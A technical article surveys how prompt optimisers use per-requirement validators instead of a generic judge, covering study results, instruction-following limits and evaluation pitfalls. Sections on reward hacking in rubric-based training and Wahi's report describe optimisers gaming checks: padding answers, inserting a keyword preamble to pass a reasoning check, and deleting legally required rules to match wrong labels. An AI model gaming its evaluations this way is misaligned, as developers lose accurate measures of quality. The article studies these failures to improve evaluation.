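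However, removing every shallow check would be a mistake here. An empty answer satisfies the ban on bookings, but the developer still needs the ban. Rubricon ranks responses, so it can discard a criterion that every response passes. A prompt optimiser needs to keep the check because it may later propose a prompt that breaks the rule. It is better to add requirements that an evasive answer fails, such as an itinerary for each day of the trip.

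Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers using Rubricon's lists and expert lists, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.364 for the selected first drafts and 0.393 for the best competing method. Merging all five drafts gave 0.402 but required 103 criteria per request, against 32 for Rubricon. Testing and pruning the criteria is therefore a clear improvement on collecting more of them, but agreement with experts is still modest. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated lists.

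### Teaching people to write requirements

People aren't naturally good at this either. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, April 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 people who had little experience of writing prompts. The participants saw examples of an application in use, such as a travel adviser or a noughts-and-crosses game, and had to write a prompt that would reproduce it. Their score was the average of the percentage of reference requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of intended features that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

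Fifteen participants spent 40 minutes practising requirements with a tutor program that pointed out missing or incorrect ones. The other fifteen watched a standard video on writing prompts and practised with ChatGPT. The first group's average score rose by 19.1 points, from 21.9 to 40.9, while the second group's rose by 0.7. When Ma and colleagues ran the prompts on the newer o3-mini, the first group gained 23 points and the second gained 2.

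They also passed the prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites a prompt to make it clearer and more structured. This raised the second group's gain to 7.3 points, still significantly below the 19.1 points that the first group gained without the tool. Prompt Maker added about one missing requirement for every two participants, such as a message for a tied game. It did not add highly customised requirements, such as crossing out the winning cells, in any of the 51 cases where the participant had left them out.

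The trial was small, and it doesn't show whether the skill lasts because participants took the test straight after the training. The tutor had reference requirements for its practice tasks, and participants could work out the test's requirements from examples. A developer with a new product has neither reference requirements nor examples. Even after training, participants earned on average less than half of the available points.

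Prompt Maker rewrites a prompt once without running it or scoring any outputs, so its result doesn't extend to every optimiser. An optimiser that scored outputs with a validator for crossed-out cells might well have found the missing line, but somebody would first have had to think of the requirement and write the validator.

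## Optimisers that use requirement scores, compared with a generic judge

Once a developer has twenty requirements and a validator for each, the simplest next step is to paste all the requirements into the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried this first, in the study that includes the travel assistant, then built two optimisers that use requirement scores. They released the study in May 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2026, but most of its target models date from 2024.

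### When the prompt states everything

The test prompts stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements for a task. When a prompt stated 19, average compliance was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, down from 98.7% for a requirement stated alone. Yang and colleagues also added health advice and lesson planning as tasks and saw a similar fall, from 95.0% to 78.5%.

An average of 85% still leaves very few answers that meet everything. If GPT-4o met each of nineteen requirements independently with that probability, only about one answer in 22 would meet them all:

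$$0.85^{19} \approx 0.046.$$

For Llama-3.3-70B it would be about one in 75. These are rough figures, since real failures are neither independent nor evenly spread.

Compliance with most requirements fell little, but for 37.5% of them it fell by more than five points, and for a few it fell far more. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 points, and Llama's compliance with a request to mention the availability of transport dropped by 63.9.

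Some of the losses come from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than five points. Compliance with a request to make a code explanation accessible to beginners fell by up to 41.1 points when the prompt also asked for details such as error handling or software dependencies. A longer, more technical explanation is harder for a beginner, and no rewording removes that conflict completely. The requirements for analogies and transport didn't obviously conflict with any others in the list. Yang and colleagues attribute losses like these to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

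That limit varies with the kind of instruction. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. The model still made 95% of the replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules. The larger GPT-4o averaged only 85% with nineteen requirements. Requirements for an itinerary compete for space and attention, whereas word replacements can't contradict one another and don't lengthen the answer.

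Newer models are better at following lists of about twenty rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules set things like the length and the closing sentence, and the others required or banned particular words. Scripts checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all of their rules.

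| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If its failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5 would need to follow each rule about 98.6% of the time to follow all twenty in 75% of essays. Twenty simple rules therefore give a good 2026 model little trouble, but forty are still difficult. Eliav's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and rules about words are easier to follow than rules about what a traveller needs to know. Even so, a developer with a current model and twenty requirements probably has less to gain from an optimiser than Yang and colleagues had with Llama-3.3-70B.

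### COPRO-R changes only the score

COPRO-R uses the same search as the optimiser COPRO, but scores prompts by average requirement accuracy instead of a judge's 1-to-10 rating.

1. The search starts from a prompt that lists nineteen of the twenty requirements.
2. A language model writes a new version of the prompt.
3. The target model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers the thirty training requests with it.
4. The validators check each answer for all twenty requirements, and the share of the 600 verdicts that are passes becomes the prompt's score.
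5. When the search has used its budget of nine prompts, COPRO-R returns the one with the highest score.

In ordinary COPRO, step 4 rates each answer once on how well it follows the prompt. COPRO-R also counts the requirement that the starting prompt leaves out, but the search receives only the average. COPRO-R therefore tests the use of requirements in the score, not in written feedback.

A printed example from the code-explanation task shows what the search changed. The original prompt was a flat list of nineteen requirements and scored 75.4%. The optimised version had fourteen numbered points under bold headings and scored 86.7%. It moved the request for an opening summary from the end of the list to the beginning and merged related items, such as error handling and edge cases. It also dropped two requirements, including one that the explanation must not describe components that aren't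 in the code. If Llama rarely describes such components, dropping this requirement doesn't lower the score on thirty training examples, but it removes a safeguard for when Llama does.

The new order may have helped. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* reports that seven models all followed rules less reliably when the rules came later in a list.

The rules in that 2026 paper were word replacements, though, so the effect may differ for requirements about content. The bold headings probably mattered less. When Eliav compared headed, bulleted lists with plain text, the share of rules that a model followed changed by less than three percentage points in 28 of 30 comparisons, and in no consistent direction.

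An obvious extension would be to tell the prompt-writing model which requirements failed. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, found difficulties with a similar approach. They used a version of TextGrad to improve a judge's prompt for rating summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. Some runs produced comments on each criterion separately, and others produced comments on all four together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how closely the comments focused on a single criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 out of 10 for separate comments to 3.7 for combined ones. Part of that fall is due to the measure itself, because a comment on four criteria can't focus on only one.

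In six of Darshan and Divekar's ten set-ups, no optimised judge prompt beat the starting prompt, which only asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Giving each criterion its own prompt worked best, with an average correlation of 0.305 with human ratings. When they combined the best separate instructions in one prompt, the correlation fell to 0.220. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B. Comments on individual requirements may still help an optimiser, but the resulting instructions have to share a prompt.

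### The Bayesian optimiser chooses what to state

Yang and colleagues' second optimiser leaves the wording alone and decides which requirements to include. Each requirement is a switch, with 1 for stated and 0 for left out. The optimiser looks for

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^{n}} f(r),$$

where $r$ is a setting of all $n$ switches and $f(r)$ is the requirement accuracy of the resulting prompt. The validators still check every requirement, stated or not.

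Twenty on/off switches can be set in 1,048,576 ways, and the optimiser can test nine of them. It picks them with a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, an algorithm from 2011 that uses the results so far to choose a promising setting to try next. As a smaller example with three requirements, suppose the optimiser has tested six of the eight possible prompts, with these invented scores.

| Friendly tone | Weather warning | Visa reminder | Requirement accuracy |
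|---|---|---|---|
| stated | stated | stated | 0.85 |
| left out | left out | stated | 0.70 |
| left out | stated | left out | 0.68 |
| stated | stated | left out | 0.66 |
| left out | left out | left out | 0.52 |
| stated | left out | left out | 0.50 |

The algorithm divides the trials into a better group and a worse group, here the top three and the bottom three. For each group, it estimates the probability that a prompt states each requirement. Two of the three better prompts state the visa reminder, and none of the worse ones do. Since three trials are too few to justify a probability of zero, the algorithm adds two imaginary prompts to each group, one that states the requirement and one that leaves it out. The probabilities for the visa reminder are then 3/5 in the better group and 1/5 in the worse group.

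Dividing the first probability by the second gives 3, so stating the visa reminder is three times as typical of the better group as of the other. The same calculation gives the other ratios.

| Requirement | Better group | Worse group | Ratio if stated | Ratio if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Weather warning | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Visa reminder | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

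The algorithm multiplies the ratios for each possible prompt. Stating the weather warning and visa reminder but leaving out the tone gives $1.5 \times 1.5 \times 3 = 6.75$, and no other combination exceeds 3. The optimiser hasn't tried that prompt yet, so it tests that one next. If the prompt scores 0.90, it joins the better group and the algorithm recalculates the ratios. With twenty switches, the algorithm draws a sample of settings that resemble the better group and tests the one with the highest ratio.

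In this example the model is friendly without being told to be, so the line about tone takes up attention and adds nothing. In the real runs, the optimiser left out 52.8% of requirements on average and 77.0% of those about format. This is consistent with the study's earlier finding that models met 70.7% of format requirements almost perfectly when the prompt didn't mention them.

The simple form of the algorithm used here considers each switch separately, so it can miss conflicts between requirements that work well alone. Nine trials also provide little information about twenty switches. Yet the choices were fairly stable when Yang and colleagues changed the training examples for code explanation. The average overlap between the two selections, measured as the number of requirements in both divided by the number in either, was 0.754. Two selections of nine would have that overlap if they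 shared almost eight, while random selections of that size would score about 0.3. If both runs began with the same random settings, some of the overlap came from that.

### Results on three tasks

Each optimiser worked on sixty prompts, twenty for each of three tasks. Each of a task's prompts left out a different one of its twenty requirements and stated the other nineteen. Llama-3.3-70B was the target model, and each run used thirty training inputs and nine candidate prompts. Yang and colleagues then measured requirement accuracy on 100 held-out inputs per task. They also tested OpenAI's prompt optimiser, which rewrites a prompt without running it or scoring any outputs.

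| Method | Code explanation | Travel | Product descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4 ± 2.1 | 80.3 ± 2.4 | 83.5 ± 2.6 | 79.7 |
| OpenAI's rewrite | 77.4 ± 4.9 | 79.8 ± 6.6 | 84.5 ± 3.1 | 80.6 |
| COPRO, generic judge | 80.4 ± 5.3 | 78.5 ± 3.3 | 86.8 ± 4.1 | 81.9 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2 ± 4.9 | 81.1 ± 2.2 | 91.3 ± 3.5 | 85.5 |
| Bayesian optimiser | 77.3 ± 2.5 | 81.0 ± 4.0 | 92.2 ± 2.8 | 83.5 |

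The last column is the unweighted average of the three tasks. Compared with the original prompts, COPRO gained about 2.2 points, COPRO-R 5.8 and the Bayesian optimiser 3.8. The study's headline gain of 4.8% is the average of the COPRO-R and Bayesian gains, so it measures improvement over an unoptimised prompt. The advantage over COPRO with a generic judge is smaller: 3.6 points for COPRO-R and 1.6 for the Bayesian optimiser.

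The gains also vary widely between tasks. COPRO-R gained 8.8 points on code explanation, so an average explanation met almost two more of the twenty requirements. On travel, it gained 0.8 points, or one more requirement met for every six itineraries. COPRO lowered the travel score by 1.8 points, which accounts for most of COPRO-R's lead over it on that task.

COPRO beat the Bayesian optimiser by 3.1 points on code explanation, even though it used the generic judge. COPRO can reorder and reword the list, while the Bayesian optimiser can only remove lines, and better presentation seems to have mattered more on this task than a more exact score. On product descriptions, the Bayesian optimiser led by 5.4 points.

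Nearly all the requirements were already in the prompts, so these experiments mostly test how well an optimiser can arrange or shorten a long list. They provide little evidence of how well it can discover what a short prompt leaves out. If a developer's prompt omits both weather and visas, requirement scores might help more than they did here, because adding each missing line could bring a large gain. But COPRO-R would still depend on a language model to propose those lines.

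### Building websites

Yang and colleagues also tried the optimisers on a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits files by itself. The starting prompt, which came from a community of Cursor code editor users, listed 25 requirements for building websites. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the finished code against all 25 requirements.

| Method | Requirement accuracy | Prompt length in tokens |
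|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 44.1% | 431 |
| OpenAI's rewrite | 50.4% | 1,158 |
| COPRO-R | 53.5% | 654 |
| Bayesian optimiser | 47.4% | 121 |

Both requirement-based optimisers improved a prompt that real developers use, but the test didn't include COPRO with a generic judge, so it can't show whether requirement scores were better than an overall rating. OpenAI's rewrite, which used no scores, gained more than the Bayesian optimiser. The Bayesian optimiser's gain was small, but it kept only eight of the 25 lines, which makes the gain more useful if prompt length matters. Even COPRO-R's prompt left almost half of the requirements unmet. The results cover a single starting prompt, and the table gives no measure of how much they vary.

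### How far the score explains the gain

The comparison between COPRO and COPRO-R is the most controlled, because they use the same search, budget and target model. GPT-4.1-mini both supplied the generic ratings and applied the language-model validators. COPRO-R scored higher than COPRO by 3.8 points on code explanation, 2.6 on travel and 4.5 on product descriptions.

But the validators returned separate verdicts and also followed detailed plans tuned to agree with a person, while the generic judge had no such preparation. Yang and colleagues didn't test a judge that received all twenty requirements and returned one rating, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from separate verdicts and how much from better instructions.

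It is less likely that the generic judge didn't know the requirements. The original prompts stated nineteen of the twenty, although the list could have shrunk during the search if the judge read the candidate prompts instead of the originals. A judge can also miss failures even when it has a list of requirements. Kutomanov's survey describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but only 21.3% did according to programmatic checks. If the generic judge missed failures on that scale, it would have struggled to distinguish a prompt that produced two omissions from one that produced four.

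COPRO-R also had an advantage in the grading, because the test used the same measure it had maximised, average requirement accuracy, scored by the same validators. Testing on new inputs can reveal a prompt that suits only the thirty training requests, but not one that exploits a validator's mistakes. A person disagreed with about 4.4% of the validators' verdicts in a sample, slightly more than COPRO-R's average lead over COPRO. Most of those errors probably affect both optimisers equally, but some of COPRO-R's lead could be validator error, because it selected prompts that these validators passed. A second set of validators, or people checking the requirements by hand, could have measured how much.

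The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations across the twenty prompts. The resulting ranges for COPRO and COPRO-R overlap on every task, but that alone doesn't make the difference unreliable. If the twenty prompts were independent, COPRO-R's lead would be about 2.3 standard errors on code explanation, 2.9 on travel and 3.7 on product descriptions. However, any two prompts for the same task share eighteen of their nineteen requirements, and they all use the same training and test inputs, so the sixty prompts are closer to three experiments than to sixty. COPRO-R scored higher on all three tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't establish how it would do on a fourth.

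COPRO-R's lead on code explanation almost disappeared when both optimisers had the same amount of money to spend. After sixty iterations, COPRO finished only 0.2 points behind nine iterations of COPRO-R, so requirement scores mainly saved time on this task. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on travel, where it would have been more revealing. COPRO's travel prompts were already worse than the originals after nine candidates, and if the generic judge favoured the wrong prompts, a longer search might have made them even worse.

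Nobody rated the overall quality of the outputs either. A code explanation can meet two more requirements but be duller or harder to use, and neither requirement accuracy nor the reported results would show it. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether requirement counts agree with overall preferences. In that study, a language model extracted written principles from small sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. A judge then counted the principles each response in a new pair satisfied and chose the response with the higher count. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same judge without principles.

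| Dataset | Pairs | Counting principles | No principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 300 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Secure code | 300 | 66.7% | 45.0% |
| Therapy responses | 300 | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Technical questions | 300 | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 44 | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Counting principles was 3.3 points more accurate on average, but only because of the secure code dataset. Without that dataset, counting was 1.2 points less accurate. An explicit list helps with secure code because a security flaw is easy to miss in well-written code. The other results suggest that a list adds little when the judge can already recognise the better response, and can reduce accuracy when it leaves out what people care about. Krishnan and colleagues tested choices between finished responses, and one judge did the counting, so the results don't show how separate validators would affect a prompt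 search.

### Shorter prompts and model updates

Based on average lengths, the Bayesian optimiser's prompts were 43% to 51% shorter than the originals on the three main tasks, although Yang and colleagues report 41% to 45%. The shorter prompts save 129 to 156 tokens per request, which is little compared with the length of an answer such as a week's itinerary. The better reason to shorten a prompt is that the remaining requirements compete with fewer others.

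The disadvantage is that a line the model doesn't need today may be necessary after an update. Yang and colleagues measured this with three versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama-3-70B, using prompts that stated ten of the twenty requirements. Most requirements were stable or improved from one version to another, but accuracy fell in 22.9% of cases. An update had a 5.9% chance of lowering accuracy by more than twenty points on a requirement the prompt didn't state, almost twice the chance for a stated requirement. An update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

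These rates allow a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose that 3% of stated requirements and 5.9% of unstated ones fall sharply with each update. A prompt that states nineteen of twenty requirements would have about 0.6 sharp falls per update, and one that states nine would have about 0.9:

$$19 \times 0.03 + 1 \times 0.059 \approx 0.63, \qquad 9 \times 0.03 + 11 \times 0.059 \approx 0.92.$$

The real difference could be larger or smaller. The Bayesian optimiser tends to leave out requirements that the model already meets, and an updated model may be more likely to keep meeting those than requirements that were met less reliably. But the rate at which a requirement is met can also drop further if it starts at 100% than if it starts at a third. Running the Bayesian optimiser's prompts on later models would have settled the question, but Yang and colleagues didn't do this.

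Accuracy on unstated requirements also varies more when the prompt changes for other reasons. Its standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. Adding a line about restaurants could therefore affect visa reminders, even if the developer changes no text about visas.

A short prompt is much safer if the developer keeps the full list of requirements and runs all the validators after every model update. These checks don't require a new prompt search. For the travel assistant, a hundred test requests would take 2,000 validator calls. If visa reminders have become rare, the developer can restore the line asking for them or rerun the optimiser with the new model. Some requirements are better left in the prompt regardless. Removing the ban on bookings may raise average accuracy by a fraction of a point, but that gain isn't worth the risk that a later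 model will offer to take payments.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between COPRO and COPRO-R with models from 2026. The closest study is *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026), which examines what happens to requirements that the prompt states but the score does not measure. Han and Kim used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write the prompts, and they registered their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

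Their main evidence comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The starting prompt told the model to reply with only a single JSON object, a format that other programs can read. It also required citations to the supplied paragraphs, an answer of at most twenty words, and the word "UNANSWERABLE" when the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad received only the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. Scripts checked the other requirements afterwards.

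The share of exact matches rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%. The optimised prompts also led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, so a limit of 200 tokens cut off between 14% and 47% of the responses before they reached an answer. The scripts counted each of these as breaking every requirement about its content. Until Han and Kim examined the failures and found this, the new prompts seemed to have made the model worse at meeting the other requirements, because the share of responses with invalid citations had risen by 10.7 to 41.6 points after subtracting the citation failures that the prompts repaired.

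With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every response contained an answer. The same prompts then scored between 54.9% and 63.9% on exact matches, and compliance on citations, length and unanswerable questions fell by at most half a point. The instruction to return nothing except JSON fared worse. Between 26% and 62% of responses now began with reasoning, compared with 2.7% for the starting prompt. (The starting prompt broke this instruction too, in over 90% of responses, but usually by adding formatting marks around the object, which a program can easily remove.)

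These results are evidence that an optimiser does not generally destroy requirements that its score leaves out. The optimised prompt kept the key phrase of an unscored requirement in 61 of 63 cases, and Haiku 4.5 mostly continued to follow these requirements. Haiku's prompt had only four unscored requirements, so they competed less than the nineteen in Llama's prompts. The evidence is limited to one target model and three runs per optimiser on each task. Han and Kim also planned the analysis of the token limit only after seeing the first results.

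In further runs, an output that broke any requirement scored zero, even if its answer was correct. With GEPA, the share of strictly valid JSON on HotpotQA rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, while exact matches fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, valid JSON rose from 63.6% to 78.4% and exact matches fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its runs on the two question-answering tasks.

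Han and Kim couldn't establish why MIPROv2 made no progress, but its starting prompt scored close to zero because of the formatting marks. Such a score makes partial improvements hard to see, since an output with the marks gets zero even after its citations are fixed. Average requirement accuracy would have risen with the citation fix, but it would also have allowed good citations to compensate for JSON that another program couldn't read.

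## Where requirement-specific evaluation fails

Requirement-specific evaluation protects a quality of the output, such as including visa reminders, only if a validator checks for it, the validator's verdicts are right, and the final score gives those verdicts enough weight.

### Requirements that nobody listed

Suppose a candidate prompt tells the travel assistant to cover everything a traveller might need. The assistant's answers then meet more of the twenty requirements, so requirement accuracy rises, but they are also twice as long. If no check measures length, the optimiser keeps the prompt, even if few travellers would read to the end.

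The clearest measurements of this problem come from model training rather than prompt search. In training, the score changes the model's weights over hundreds of steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, each with its own list of criteria. A fairly strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers. Three frontier models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

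On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The criteria help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list useful facts than all the ways an answer can be wordy or misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and they describe the link between the criteria and the decline as a correlation.

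A prompt search that tries nine candidates optimises the score much less than hundreds of training steps do. In Han and Kim's prompt searches, responses still met most of the unscored requirements. But they got longer, and the prompt's length rule covered only the answer inside the JSON object. In the rerun with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the 90th percentile of response length rose from 85 tokens with the starting prompt to between 235 and 355 with the optimised prompts. The extra text was mostly reasoning, which improved accuracy, so many developers would accept it. Others pay for every token or have users waiting for an answer, and the score didn't account for price or delay. Singhal and colleagues found a prompt with a similar fault. It demanded exactly 65 sentences, and no check covered padding.

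One remedy is to add checks for things to avoid, such as excessive length or unsupported claims. A generic judge can also help, because it may detect faults that nobody thought to list, as the frontier models did when they judged without criteria. But the result can depend heavily on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) describes a similar comparison after training on scientific questions, in which one judge without criteria preferred the original model in 1.2% of pairs and another preferred it in 90.3%.

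Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, combine the two kinds of evaluation in model training. They take an overall preference score $v$ and subtract the part that the rubric scores can predict:

$$e = v - \sum_{d} \beta_d r_d$$

Here $r_d$ is the score for one group of criteria, such as factual reliability, and $\beta_d$ comes from a linear regression. A low $e$ means an answer is worse overall than its rubric scores predict. Adding the remainder $e$ to the reward worked better in the chat experiments than using either score alone or adding the two scores together.

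For the travel assistant, a developer could read the itineraries with the lowest $e$ and look for a missing requirement. Some would probably have a low $e$ only because they are plainly written, since the remainder also contains the judge's own style preferences. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the criteria before training starts.

### Mistakes by the validators

In Wahi's field report, an optimiser exploited a check on reasoning. Each case in the compliance suites included a human reviewer's written reason for a decision about a contract clause, and a language model compared the system's explanation with that reason. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms that scored well on the check. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not become more precise at finding defects.

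The rise in score may have been partly deserved. In another case, the system and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The system's explanation was that the contractor couldn't control the target, and the reviewer's was that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The check failed the system's explanation because it lacked a particular phrase. If the check had been failing other sound explanations in the same way, the preamble would have turned some of those wrong fails into passes. But the higher score didn't mean that the system's reasoning had improved.

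The increase from 23.1% to 80.0% is large, but its exact size means little. The compliance suites had at most 19 cases, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%. The two rates therefore seem to come from different numbers of cases, and Wahi doesn't explain why.

A generic judge without access to the reviewer's reason would have no set phrase to look for, though it might also give higher scores for confident legal vocabulary. Separate scores at least made the problem visible, because the reasoning score rose while precision stayed the same. A single overall score would have made the change look like a general improvement.

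Scripts can make consistent mistakes as well. In the same suites, a script compared the words the system quoted with the words the reviewer had flagged. It divided the number of words the two passages shared by the number that appeared in either, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer flagged 60 words and the system quoted only the 25 of them that mattered, the correct answer would fail with a score of 25/60, or 0.42. An optimiser could raise this score by telling the system to copy whole clauses.

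Mahmoud and colleagues measured how validator errors build up during training. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of the validator's newly passed criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the validator on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the frontier models on 92.1% of criteria before training. Its error rate among new passes was much higher than its earlier disagreement rate, because training favours answers that the validator overrates. Prompt search should have the same effect, though probably a weaker one. A validator that agrees with people on 95% of ordinary itineraries could therefore be wrong about a much larger share of an optimised prompt's apparent gains.

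In 36.0% of the wrong passes, the answer met only part of a requirement with several parts. In 34.6%, the validator credited something the answer only implied, and in the remaining 29.4% it accepted a related statement in place of the required one. A visa validator would make the last mistake if it passed an itinerary that told the traveller to bring a passport but didn't mention visas. Sensible responses would be to split requirements that have several parts and to ask the validator to quote the relevant sentence, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test either.

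Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make validator errors harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the validator and checked the results with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell 21.5 points from its peak when they used all the criteria at every step, and 16.4 points when they left out about half.

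A prompt optimiser could use a different ten of the twenty requirements in each round, as long as it tested every prompt in that round on the same ten. This would also save validator calls. But scores from different rounds would not be comparable, so the optimiser would have to test the finalists on the full list. Any safety rule should stay in every round. None of these studies has tried the method in a prompt search.

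### Wrong labels

A check can also fail because its reference answer is wrong. In Wahi's report, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for specific text. If that text was missing, the program labelled the contract clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The system correctly reported the omission, but the label marked the agreement as compliant, so the evaluation counted the finding as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the system agree more with the labels but worse at checking compliance. Wahi treats this as a loss of capability, unlike the vocabulary case, in which precision stayed the same. Wahi doesn't report how many labels were wrong or how large the loss was.

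If a rule rarely applies, a few wrong labels can be enough for deleting it to raise the score. Suppose that three of thirty test agreements lack the tax clauses, and that two of those three have the wrong label. Without the tax rules, the system matches those two labels and no longer matches the third, so the score rises even though 28 of the 30 labels are correct. The score would probably also rise on a held-out set from the same faulty program.

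Developers can catch some of these errors by comparing labels with reviewers' comments before the search and by treating missing labels as missing. They can also review every rule the optimiser deletes. Wahi suggests asking whether a new rule would still be right with entirely different test cases, and developers can ask the same about a deleted rule. The tax rules come from the law, so they would still be right with a different set of contracts.

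A generic judge without access to the labels would avoid this error. It might credit the system for finding the missing tax clauses, but only if it had information that the jurisdiction required them. If the developer gave it the labels as reference answers, it would probably repeat the error.

Default values can corrupt scores in other ways. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, so the program filled in a 3 each time. Because the human scores were often close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken prompt. When a validator returns no readable verdict, the program should record an error, not a pass or an average score.

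### What an average hides

Requirement accuracy is an average, so good results on many requirements can make up for complete failure on one. Suppose the travel assistant has twenty requirements, and one is a safety rule against asking for card details. Prompt A meets each of the other nineteen 95% of the time but breaks the safety rule in every answer. Its score is

$$\frac{19 \times 0.95 + 0}{20} = 0.9025.$$

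The next table compares it with two other invented prompts.

| Prompt | Other nineteen requirements | Safety rule | Plain average | Average with a weight of 5 for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 90.3% | 75.2% |
| B | 89% | 90% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| C | 85% | 100% | 85.8% | 88.1% |

The plain average selects A. Giving the safety rule a weight of 5 selects B, which asks for card details in one answer out of ten. Any weight above 7.6 would select C, but if B broke the rule only once in a hundred answers, the weight would have to be above 76. Weights take little effort to apply and are easy to read, but they always allow good enough results on other requirements to offset a violation.

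A minimum threshold prevents that trade. If the optimiser considers only prompts with no safety violations in testing, it selects C. However, this makes the selection more sensitive to chance and to validator errors. A prompt that breaks the rule in 2% of answers has a 55% chance of showing no violations in thirty tests. If the validator wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a prompt that never breaks the rule has a 45% chance of being rejected over the same number of tests.

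Strict thresholds on every requirement can stop the search from improving anything. Han and Kim tried a filter that rejected a prompt if it broke any unscored requirement more often than the starting prompt did. On HotpotQA, all 21 optimised candidates failed, largely because a short output limit had cut off their answers. Every run therefore returned the starting prompt, which gave an exact match on only 18.7% of questions. In three runs, the starting prompt itself failed by one or two answers when they tested it against its own earlier results. Thresholds are more practical when they cover only the most important requirements, have enough test cases to measure each one, and allow for some noise in all but the strictest rules.

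Pareto selection avoids choosing weights during the search. It discards a prompt only if another is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. It would keep A, B and C, since each improvement on the safety rule comes with a loss elsewhere. This preserves prompts that are good at different things, but the developer still has to choose one at the end. It also discards very little when there are many requirements. If nine prompts had twenty unrelated scores each, the chance that any prompt would beat another on all twenty is about one in 15,000. (GEPA uses a form of Pareto selection, but it normally compares scores on different requests, not on different requirements.)

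Another option is to group related requirements and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. If an answer meets the requirements in group $G$ independently with probabilities $p_i$, the expected credit is

$$w_G \prod_{i \in G} p_i$$

where $w_G$ is the group's weight. Suppose a group has three requirements with pass rates of 90%, 90% and 20%. Raising one of the high rates by ten points adds 0.018 to the expected credit when the weight is 1, while raising the low rate by ten points adds 0.081. A plain average would reward both changes equally. The disadvantage is that partial progress earns little when several requirements in the group still fail.

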